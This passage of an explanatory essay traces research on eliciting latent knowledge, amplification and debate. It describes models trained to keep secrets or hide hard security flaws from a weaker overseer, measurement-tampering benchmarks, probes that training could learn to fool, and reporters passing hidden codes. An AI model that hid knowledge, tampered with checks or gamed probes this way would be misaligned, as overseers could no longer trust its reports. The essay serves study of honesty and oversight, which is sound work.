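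They also found that CCS mostly agrees with a standard technique that looks for the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. A similar comparison by Scott Emmons, using the original paper's figures, found the simpler technique 97–98% as effective. The useful step seems to have been writing each question as a matched pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes explicit the hidden assumption that truth is the most prominent difference left after researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". That assumption may be false.

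Farquhar and colleagues object to Burns's plan. They argue that models probably represent many points of view, because text on the internet comes from people with different politics, superstitions and cultures. A commenter on the post had gone further, supposing that a model stores each of 100 facts separately. A feature that gets any chosen set of those facts backwards would then be just as consistent as the truth, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. The commenter didn't expect real models to store every fact separately, but thought they might store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts. Nobody has counted the truth-like features in a large model, so the guess about their number remains open, though it looks less safe than it did in 2022.

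Work on training models without human labels continued after the criticism. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, introduced an algorithm that did about as well as training on human labels at spotting common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging which replies are helpful. A chat assistant trained this way also outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. All three comparisons used questions that people can answer, so they don't show that a model's answers would stay honest where human labels are impossible.

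### When the evidence and the truth come apart

Two studies from 2023 built tasks that, unlike film reviews, can distinguish a report of the truth from a report of what people would believe.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) stayed closest to the ELK report's example of a diamond in a vault. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list containing an object called Diamond, and a robber and a protector each run a few lines of code on it. Three measurements then check the greatest hardness and the greatest shine among the objects in the vault, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. A robber can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two checks.

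A model learns to predict the measurements, and the researchers try to get it to report whether the diamond is there. They have a trusted set of simple programs in which nobody can tamper successfully, and an untrusted set in which some of the good measurements are fake. As in the ELK report, the model could fit the trusted set equally well by reporting whether the diamond is there or whether all the measurements look good.

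The score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the better methods uses cases where the measurements disagree, such as when the hardness is right but the shine is wrong. A probe that learns to recognise these anomalies may also recognise tampering that makes every measurement look right.

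On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well these techniques did, writing in one place that none comes close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that all four nearly match it. Results were weaker elsewhere. No technique did much better than the baselines on the most realistic dataset, where a model has to judge whether a function that passes all its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. In a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, some baselines did worse than guessing, because what they had learned from the trusted stories led to wrong answers on the others.

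This benchmark keeps the central difficulty of ELK but drops most of the setting. People wrote the tampering by hand, using 105 templates for the robber's and protector's code, so no model had searched for a trick that its overseers couldn't imagine. The method based on disagreement also needs several measurements that sometimes fail separately, so it would have nothing to learn from if the robber always fooled every sensor at once.

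Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. For the sum 23 + 45, a model should accept 68 if the prompt names Alice, and 78 if it names Bob, because the mistake is to add one to the first digit. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets.

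The hidden knowledge is the right answer to a question put to Bob. A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn either the truth or what the model is about to output, since the two match for Alice but differ for Bob. In the most important test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and then had to give the right answers to Bob's hardest. In the results, 0% is the score of a probe that learned Bob's mistakes, and 100% is the score of one that learned the truth from Alice.

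| Probe | Uses correct answers | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on matched pairs | Yes | 75% | Not tested |
| CCS | Only to tell "true" from "false" | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation | Only to tell "true" from "false" | 54% | 36% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for learning Bob's mistakes and 0.87 for learning from Alice. On questions of ordinary difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap. This is encouraging because the probe was given no information about Bob. The last column is discouraging for unsupervised methods, because their main appeal is that they can learn from questions nobody can label, and using those questions made them worse. Their one advantage was that they rarely reproduced Bob's answers.

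Probes on the model's middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that works nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. When they asked Mistral 7B the questions in a mixture of phrasings instead of one, CCS dropped from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on matched pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

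They also tried a simple version of ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection, using a detector that learns what the model's activations look like on trusted questions and flags unusual ones. Trained on Alice's easy questions, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so it probably wasn't just detecting his name.

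The study does not address models that use concepts people don't share. A question like "Is 78 the sum of 23 and 45?" means the same to the model and the researchers, so the probe doesn't need to translate the model's concepts into human ones. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, and the researchers produced them by training only a small add-on to each model. When they retrained all of each model's weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap rather than 76%, though on a slightly smaller set of models.

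### Models that hide what they know

By 2025 the practical worry had changed somewhat. Newer studies train models to conceal information, whereas the human simulator described in the ELK report does not require any intent to conceal.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of language model that keep a secret. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", that it must never mention. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, and won't reveal it. The last answers health and lifestyle questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. A smaller model, the auditor, gets the output of an elicitation technique and has one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the instruction.

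In the best techniques overall, which didn't look inside the model, the researchers wrote the opening of its reply, such as "My secret is", and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. Tools that read the activations also helped the auditor, but less. This finding is useful to anyone who has to audit a model without access to its weights. It has rather little bearing on ELK, because these techniques work only if the model can put the secret into words and has learned to withhold it in its own replies. A human simulator asked to complete "The diamond is" would write whatever people would believe.

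A model whose secret is so easy to extract is also a poor test of more advanced methods. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a good test model should withhold only information its overseer would fail to notice, keep withholding it under pressure, and still have the knowledge it withholds. Otherwise a method may succeed because the model hides its knowledge poorly, or fail because training destroyed that knowledge.

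The task is to find security flaws in C and C++ code. On the hard test examples, the weaker model, which acts as overseer, finds about 8% of the flaws, and the stronger model finds about 71% before any training to conceal them. The researchers then train the stronger model to report easy flaws and call code with hard ones secure. They try seven ways to make it reveal the hard flaws, including ten rounds of questioning, adding noise to its weights and retraining it on answers written in pirate English. Their final version resists much better than earlier models trained to keep secrets, and it withstands the pirate-English retraining without having been trained against it.

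This comes closer to the case people worry about, in which a capable model hides a flaw from a reviewer who wouldn't find it alone. Two simplifications make the problem easier than it looks. First, flaws are classed as easy or hard by category, with two easy categories and seven hard ones, so the model can learn which topics to keep quiet about without working out what its overseer knows. Second, the researchers confirm that the model still has the knowledge by finding the flaw in its written reasoning, which the overseer can't see. The predictor in the ELK report produced no written reasoning that could be checked this way.

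*MechELK* and similar work continue to look for latent knowledge inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for reading and changing activations, and reports a 13.8% improvement over CCS at detecting deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its trainers' aims. CCS is now a weak baseline, so the reported 34% reduction in false positives compared with ordinary probes is perhaps more informative.

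Others try to train honesty directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to careful, then asking it, once in use, to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The hope is that the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would want. The ELK report's counterexample of a reporter that copies an ideal human observer seems to apply here too. Whether real models extend the pattern from "careful" to "correct" is an empirical question, close to the one Christiano wanted answered in 2021.

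### Average accuracy and the worst case

In the ELK report, one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. The experiments mostly report averages, so they arguably replaced that standard. Burns and colleagues did so openly, describing ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress.

The averages hide failures. CCS beat direct questioning by four points overall but did two points worse on the model RoBERTa. In the quirky models, the best probe's 75% is an average of results that range from 40% on science questions to 92% on product reviews and geography, excluding two datasets where the comparison hardly works. Even Finke and colleagues, who set out to build a difficult opponent, define robustness as an average over their seven attacks. If six attacks recovered nothing and the seventh recovered 70% of the hidden flaws,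 the model would score 0.90, even though an overseer who could try all seven would find most of the flaws.

A good reply to the charge is that a method that works in the worst case must also work in the ordinary cases people can test today. A method that fails on average therefore can't succeed in the worst case, and an afternoon's experiment may save months of theoretical work. Even a single clear failure is enough to rule out a worst-case solution. In the "Banana" experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took the breaker's role, using a real model instead of an imagined one. They concede that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything so drastic, but their second experiment produced a similar failure with a more realistic distraction, Alice's opinion.

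The reply applies only to failures, and only under two conditions. Good average results don't show that a method is safe, because the dangerous case may be rare or may not exist yet. Every study here used questions with known answers because, as Mallen and colleagues explain, there would be nothing to measure progress against in areas where experts struggle. For a failure to count against a method, the model has to know the answer, since no method can extract knowledge the model lacks. The experiment also has to test the method as its designers intended. If CCS fails on one random start and works on the next, this may count against the search procedure more than against the idea of using consistency. For this reason, the theorem and the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are more convincing together than either would be alone.

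In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Their running example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. If the developers' gauge works whenever they check answers about wind, a system that reports the wind gets the same marks as one that reports what the developers will conclude. If the gauge then jams at zero on a stormy day, only the first system mentions the storm. Training that doesn't favour one system over the other may produce either.

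The theorem restates the ELK report's main counterexample with exact definitions, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof covers only training that depends on behaviour alone, so it doesn't apply to methods that look at a model's internals, including every probe in these experiments. It also shows only that such training cannot guarantee an honest system. A training method that produced an honest system 99 times in 100 would be consistent with the theorem and would still fail the report's standard.

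How much that matters depends on how people use the method. A commenter on Burns's post objected that a technique that relies on lucky features of current models probably isn't robust enough to train against. If developers reward a model for passing a probe, the model may learn to produce activations that pass. The commenter thought such a probe could still be a useful check so long as nobody optimized much against it. Burns agreed that his proposal wouldn't withstand that kind of training, but thought the easier problem contained much of the difficulty and was worth solving first. A later reviewer of the post was more pessimistic about the worst case and doubted that language models contain a single "truth" direction, but still thought the average case was worth studying. None of these views conflicts with the ELK report, which asks for a reporter that developers can safely use during training.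 Nobody has yet shown that a probe meets that requirement.

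## Which versions later researchers, courses and companies used

There is no record of what researchers read before they write, so the usual evidence is what they cite. This favours papers, because someone who learned an idea from a blog post may still cite the paper. Forum discussions, contests and company announcements often refer to different texts.

### A sample of ten works

The ten works below are a sample, and a small one. They come from different years, take up different proposals, and make it reasonably clear where they got at least one idea. Seven are papers on debate or latent knowledge discussed above. The other three are:

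- *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind that came out a month after the amplification paper
- Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), a start-up's announcement of its first language models
- *ELK Shard Theory*, by Mini and Bousfield, a short informal proposal for training honest reporters

| Later work | What it draws on | For what |
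|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Both 2018 papers and a 2017 post by Christiano | A training method, an analogy with complexity theory, and earlier statements of the problem |
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | The ELK report | The problem, which they study empirically |
| Roger and colleagues, 2023 | The ELK report | The diamond in the vault |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 | Burns's paper and his post | The method from the paper, and from the post the plan they argue against |
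| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | The debate paper and the 2020 post on obfuscated arguments | The game from the paper, and its main flaw from the post |
| Deep Cogito, 2025 | The amplification paper, and a name from informal writing | A way to improve language models |
| *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, 2026 | The debate paper | The origin of AI debate |
| *Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026 | The debate paper | The origin of AI debate |
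| *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs*, 2026 | ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments | The question of whether a general framework exists |
| Mini and Bousfield | A forum post about the ELK prize | A proposal they extend |

Nine of the ten use a formal text, and four of those also take something from informal writing. Only Mini and Bousfield seem to rely on a post alone. These counts are weak evidence of how common each practice is, since eight of the ten are themselves papers. Some of the papers also cite their authors' own earlier work. Irving co-wrote the debate paper and two of the later papers that build on it, so he already knew its contents.

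The table suggests that people go to the debate paper for a definition of the game, which they need to prove theorems about it or run experiments, and to the posts for objections. The best example is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano described it in a forum post, so researchers who wanted to solve it had to start there.

### An argument without a citation

The DeepMind agenda is the most useful case, because Leike and colleagues cite so much and still leave the source of one central argument unclear. They propose to train an agent on a reward model, which is a second model that has learned from a user's feedback what the user wants. Some tasks are too hard for the user to judge, so they add a recursive version:

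1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on tasks they can judge alone.
2. A₁ helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂.
3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on.

In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. The user doesn't have time to read every draft, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel.

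Leike and colleagues call this an instance of iterated amplification and cite the 2018 paper. They also credit the debate paper with the analogy to complexity theory, in which adding an assistant allows harder questions, just as adding a turn to a debate does. In the introduction, they list Christiano's 2017 post "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" among many earlier attempts to define the problem.

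They then argue that the whole series of agents could be aligned if reward modeling produces aligned agents and one agent's mistakes don't grow as they pass to the next. The argument works like a proof by induction. They ask whether groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could keep the errors small.

This is very close to Christiano's argument in "Benign model-free RL", including the worry about compounding errors. He and his co-authors left that argument out of the amplification paper, so Leike and colleagues, who give no source for it, can't have got it there. They may have read it in the posts, or heard it in conversation, since they thank Christiano, Irving, Barnes and Zhu for detailed feedback. They may also have thought of it themselves, because induction is a natural way to reason about any method that trains each agent with the help of the last.

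A citation count would show this agenda as two uses of the papers and one of a post. It would leave out the induction, which is probably the most interesting part of the agenda for the history of amplification.

The agenda also makes it harder to excuse the amplification paper's lack of references to posts. Leike and colleagues cite pages from LessWrong, Arbital and ai-alignment.com in the same bibliography as conference papers, so this was evidently acceptable for researchers at a large company in 2018.

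### Explanations, critiques and courses

A list of LessWrong posts about Christiano's method has 63 entries, the latest from January 2025. Eleven were written before the amplification paper appeared on 19 October 2018, so they can only be about the blog version. These include Yudkowsky's critique, Zhu's FAQ and two critiques by Stuart Armstrong. One of Armstrong's critiques, "Disagreement with Paul: alignment induction", disputes an inductive argument that someone who had read only the paper wouldn't know about.

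The forum copy of "Benign model-free RL", with the full safety argument, had a vote score of 15, and the link to the paper had 29. Zhu's FAQ had 128, Yudkowsky's critique had 124, and the 2020 survey of 11 proposals had the most, with 220. Many readers had probably seen "Benign model-free RL" on Christiano's own site in 2017, so its score understates its audience. Even so, people on the forum seem to have learned about amplification mostly from other people's explanations, and less from either of the original versions.

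Explanations can introduce mistakes, and this is more likely when the blog version keeps changing. Chi Nguyen spent about four weeks writing an explainer on amplification, which she published a year later, in August 2020. Christiano reviewed part of it, and Nguyen included his comments in the text, several of them corrections. For example, she had written that in his view a corrigible agent is also trying to do what its user wants. He answered, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)". He also objected to her description of amplification as a safe version of self-play, and said he wanted to compete with deep learning more broadly.

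A paper stays the same, which is an advantage for anyone citing it, though one that has little to do with rigour. A description of the five puzzles from 2018 will still be right in ten years, but anyone who cited Christiano's April 2018 view of corrigibility was out of date by the time Nguyen published.

There is little evidence from courses. The LessWrong list includes the February 2019 launch of RAISE, a project to teach AI safety online, and a 2023 teaching text on splitting up tasks for oversight. Both suggest that teachers considered amplification worth covering, but it is unclear from the titles whether students read the paper, the posts or somebody's summary. A summary is a reasonable guess, given the length of the original sequence.

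The ELK report may have reached some people who had missed Christiano's earlier posts. In August 2022, Evan Murphy published a post called "Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA". Christiano had expressed the doubt behind that counterexample two years earlier, in his posts on inaccessible information.

### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also paid people to engage with its report, which nobody had done for the 2018 papers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a way to train an honest reporter. An entry had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need to invent a new one, but it didn't have to solve the problem. The top prize was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that was either very promising or hard to break.

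By 14 January 2022, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals, and 8 of them received $70,000 between them, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Most entries arrived in the following month:

| | Whole contest |
|---|---|
| Proposals | 197 |
| Prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 | 32 |
| Honorable mentions of $1,000 | 24 |
| Total awarded | $274,000 |

The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. The Alignment Research Center said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and that it was surprised by how many entries there were and how good they were. But it said most explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how often people would arrive at the same idea.

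ARC grouped the winning entries by approach, and 16 fall under one heading, more than under all the others combined. These entries would reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing what the predictor is computing. A human simulator reports only what people would believe, so its answers should carry less information about the predictor than true answers would.

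A reporter can pass on information without telling the truth. It might output "yes, the diamond is there" when one of the predictor's values is high, and "the diamond is there, yes" when it is low. The second AI could learn this code, but a person would think both answers meant the same thing. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other.

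ARC's next counterexample uses facts that people can't check and that have little to do with anything else. If someone asks what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can pick any plausible answer and use the choice as its code. ARC considered this a real addition to its assumptions, so it paid for the entries that had made the addition necessary.

A more unusual entry, from Sam Marks, imagined the same theft carried out faster and faster. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it happens between two frames of the video. An honest reporter would describe the last two attempts in nearly the same way, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. ARC replied that the predictor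 might store the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can make it describe a very different world, so the honest reporter might be the one whose answers change sharply.

### What the contest was for

It may be wrong to judge the contest as a search for a solution, though by that measure it was a disappointment. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety work, explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might hire. He then entered and appears among the winners twice. ARC said that a major purpose was to help people understand its method, and invited them to ask questions "no matter how 'dumb' they are".

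One participant who later reviewed the report on LessWrong said that most of its value had come from seeing the builder and breaker at work. In early 2022, people in Berkeley discussed their proposals over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats about ELK. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK. The reviewer had also invited a friend to Berkeley to work on the contest, and that friend ended up doing safety research at Anthropic.

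The same review compares the ELK report to a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. People at the time asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, what would remain if someone solved it, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent and therefore dangerous. The reviewer also found the argument for the worst-case standard unconvincing, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they improve the odds. Christiano later answered some of these questions in comments, so readers had to go to a forum to find out how the report fitted into the larger plan. The amplification paper had the same problem to a greater degree.

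Other reviewers were more enthusiastic. One called it among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the field. Another praised it but admitted giving up after a few pages. A LessWrong moderator wrote that a typical blog post by Christiano had felt like a single ingredient for an unknown recipe, and that this report was one of the first that felt like the whole meal.

These reviewers all chose to write about the report, so they probably liked it more than the average reader did. People who give up on a report early rarely review it.

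The contest also reached people outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explained the problem to a general audience and called ELK a "technical report / contest / paradigm". All three labels fit, and by then it was hard to tell which one people meant when they said they were working on ELK. Mini and Bousfield, for instance, began from one of the contest's winning strategies, which trains a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, and linked to the forum post that described it.

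Vikrant Varma shared a prize in the contest with two others, and the following year he co-wrote the paper by Farquhar and colleagues on why unsupervised probes fail. According to the contest rules, better data alone probably wouldn't solve ELK, because training would have to depend on a model's structure as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this in 2026, showing that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest model. Whether the contest influenced the theorem is unclear, since anyone who thinks about the human simulator for long enough may come to suspect the same thing.

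### Deep Cogito and the name

In April 2025, Deep Cogito released language models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and said it had trained them by "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA. The company defines amplification as using extra computation to produce a better answer, for example by having the model reason at length, check its work or pick the best of several attempts. It defines distillation as training the model on the results until it can reach answers of that quality more directly.

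Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of tax questions correctly on its first attempt, and 80% if it makes several attempts and checks them. After training on the checked answers, it might get 75% right on its first attempt. Checking may then raise that to 88%, and the cycle can repeat. The company says it used the method for all kinds of tasks, including ones without checkable answers.

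Deep Cogito's method has the same two steps as Christiano's, and Christiano said in a comment that he meant iterated amplification as a very general framework. He didn't think a person was essential to it. Deep Cogito compares its method to AlphaGo on its website, and its chief executive repeated the comparison in VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*. That comparison has a basis in the 2018 paper, where Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to Expert Iteration.

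In April the company called IDA "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence", but it gave no reason to think that either step keeps a model aligned. Everything after that claim is about capability: scores on standard tests, the 75 days a small team took to develop the models, and a comparison with larger models from Meta. If the model checks its answers partly by how convincing they sound, each round will train it to be more convincing, and people could detect this from the tax questions only if they knew the right answers.

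Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (July 2025) announced four larger models and said that training all eight cost less than $3.5 million. It no longer uses the word "alignment". It acknowledges that developers will need reliable ways to supervise AI systems much smarter than humans, but doesn't offer any.

Deep Cogito's method meets Christiano's condition that the overseer be smarter than the agent it trains, since a model with extra time to think is usually smarter than the same model without it. But the company doesn't discuss whether the process starts with an aligned model or whether amplification keeps it aligned.

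The company's April page gives two references for IDA. One is the amplification paper, according to Clay (2025), *Personal Interpretation of Cogito Trained with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)*, a blog post by someone who had tried the models and liked them. That paper calls the method "Iterated Amplification", so the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" must have come, directly or indirectly, from elsewhere. The longer name comes from informal writing. Christiano said in a 2018 forum discussion that it was probably his favourite, and that he thought Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Dewey had come up with it. Cotra used it as the title of an explanation of his agenda.

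One person in that discussion had already objected that the name was too general, since it seemed to cover what AlphaGo Zero did. The name distinguished Christiano's approach from MIRI's, but not from some AI systems that already existed. Seven years later, a company adopted the name in this general sense.

Clay looks up the paper, as a careful reader should, and accurately summarises its training loop, in which one model learns to imitate the person and another learns to answer directly. He notices that this doesn't explain how Cogito works, and guesses that the company changed the procedure. He doesn't ask how the procedure is supposed to keep a model safe, and nothing in the paper would have prompted him to, because it leaves out that explanation.

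A reader who goes from Deep Cogito's page to the paper it cites will find the training method in both but won't find the safety argument in either. It would be unfair to blame the paper for the company's omission, because the company may have read everything Christiano wrote and decided that a product announcement was the wrong place for the argument.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano doubted that his writing on amplification had made a difference. In a 2018 comment, he wrote that recursive reward modeling fits his framework but that, as he understood it, DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. He thought it quite likely that AI developers would train systems this way even if they never read his work, because it was the most natural approach with the techniques of the time. AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration had appeared at around the same time as his proposals and had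 the same structure. He had introduced the concept mainly as a tool for analysis, and worried that naming it had made it harder for other people to get credit.

This is good evidence, partly because most people in his position would have an incentive to say the opposite. The history of debate also fits it. Irving arrived at the idea by thinking about AlphaGo and explanations, while Christiano had described most of its parts in 2014.

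"Mostly independently" does not rule out some influence. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, three of the six people who wrote the DeepMind agenda, had written a paper with Christiano the year before on learning from human preferences. The ELK entrants who reached the same idea had all started from the same report, including its diamond example and its two reporters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

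The case that the papers mattered is strongest for debate. Researchers might well have trained models to argue with each other even without the paper, but they later proved theorems to answer specific questions about the game that Irving and colleagues defined, such as what happens if the debaters have limited computing power. It is hard to imagine that work without exact rules and a first theorem to improve on.

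The posts' influence is clearest in discussions of the methods' problems. Armstrong and Yudkowsky had only informal versions of amplification to criticize, and the theory of debate changed direction because of the post on obfuscated arguments. Burns also used a post to publish his guess about how many truth-like features a model contains, and Farquhar and colleagues responded to it in a paper.

The argument that others would have developed these ideas independently is strongest for the training loop itself. A company that finds a way for its models to learn from their own best work can sell better models, so somebody was bound to try it. Companies had much less commercial reason to ask whether a thousandth copy would still have the first one's goals, or whether a model would reveal a theft that no person could see. Christiano expected other people to find the method without him, but he didn't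 say the same about the argument for why it might be safe.
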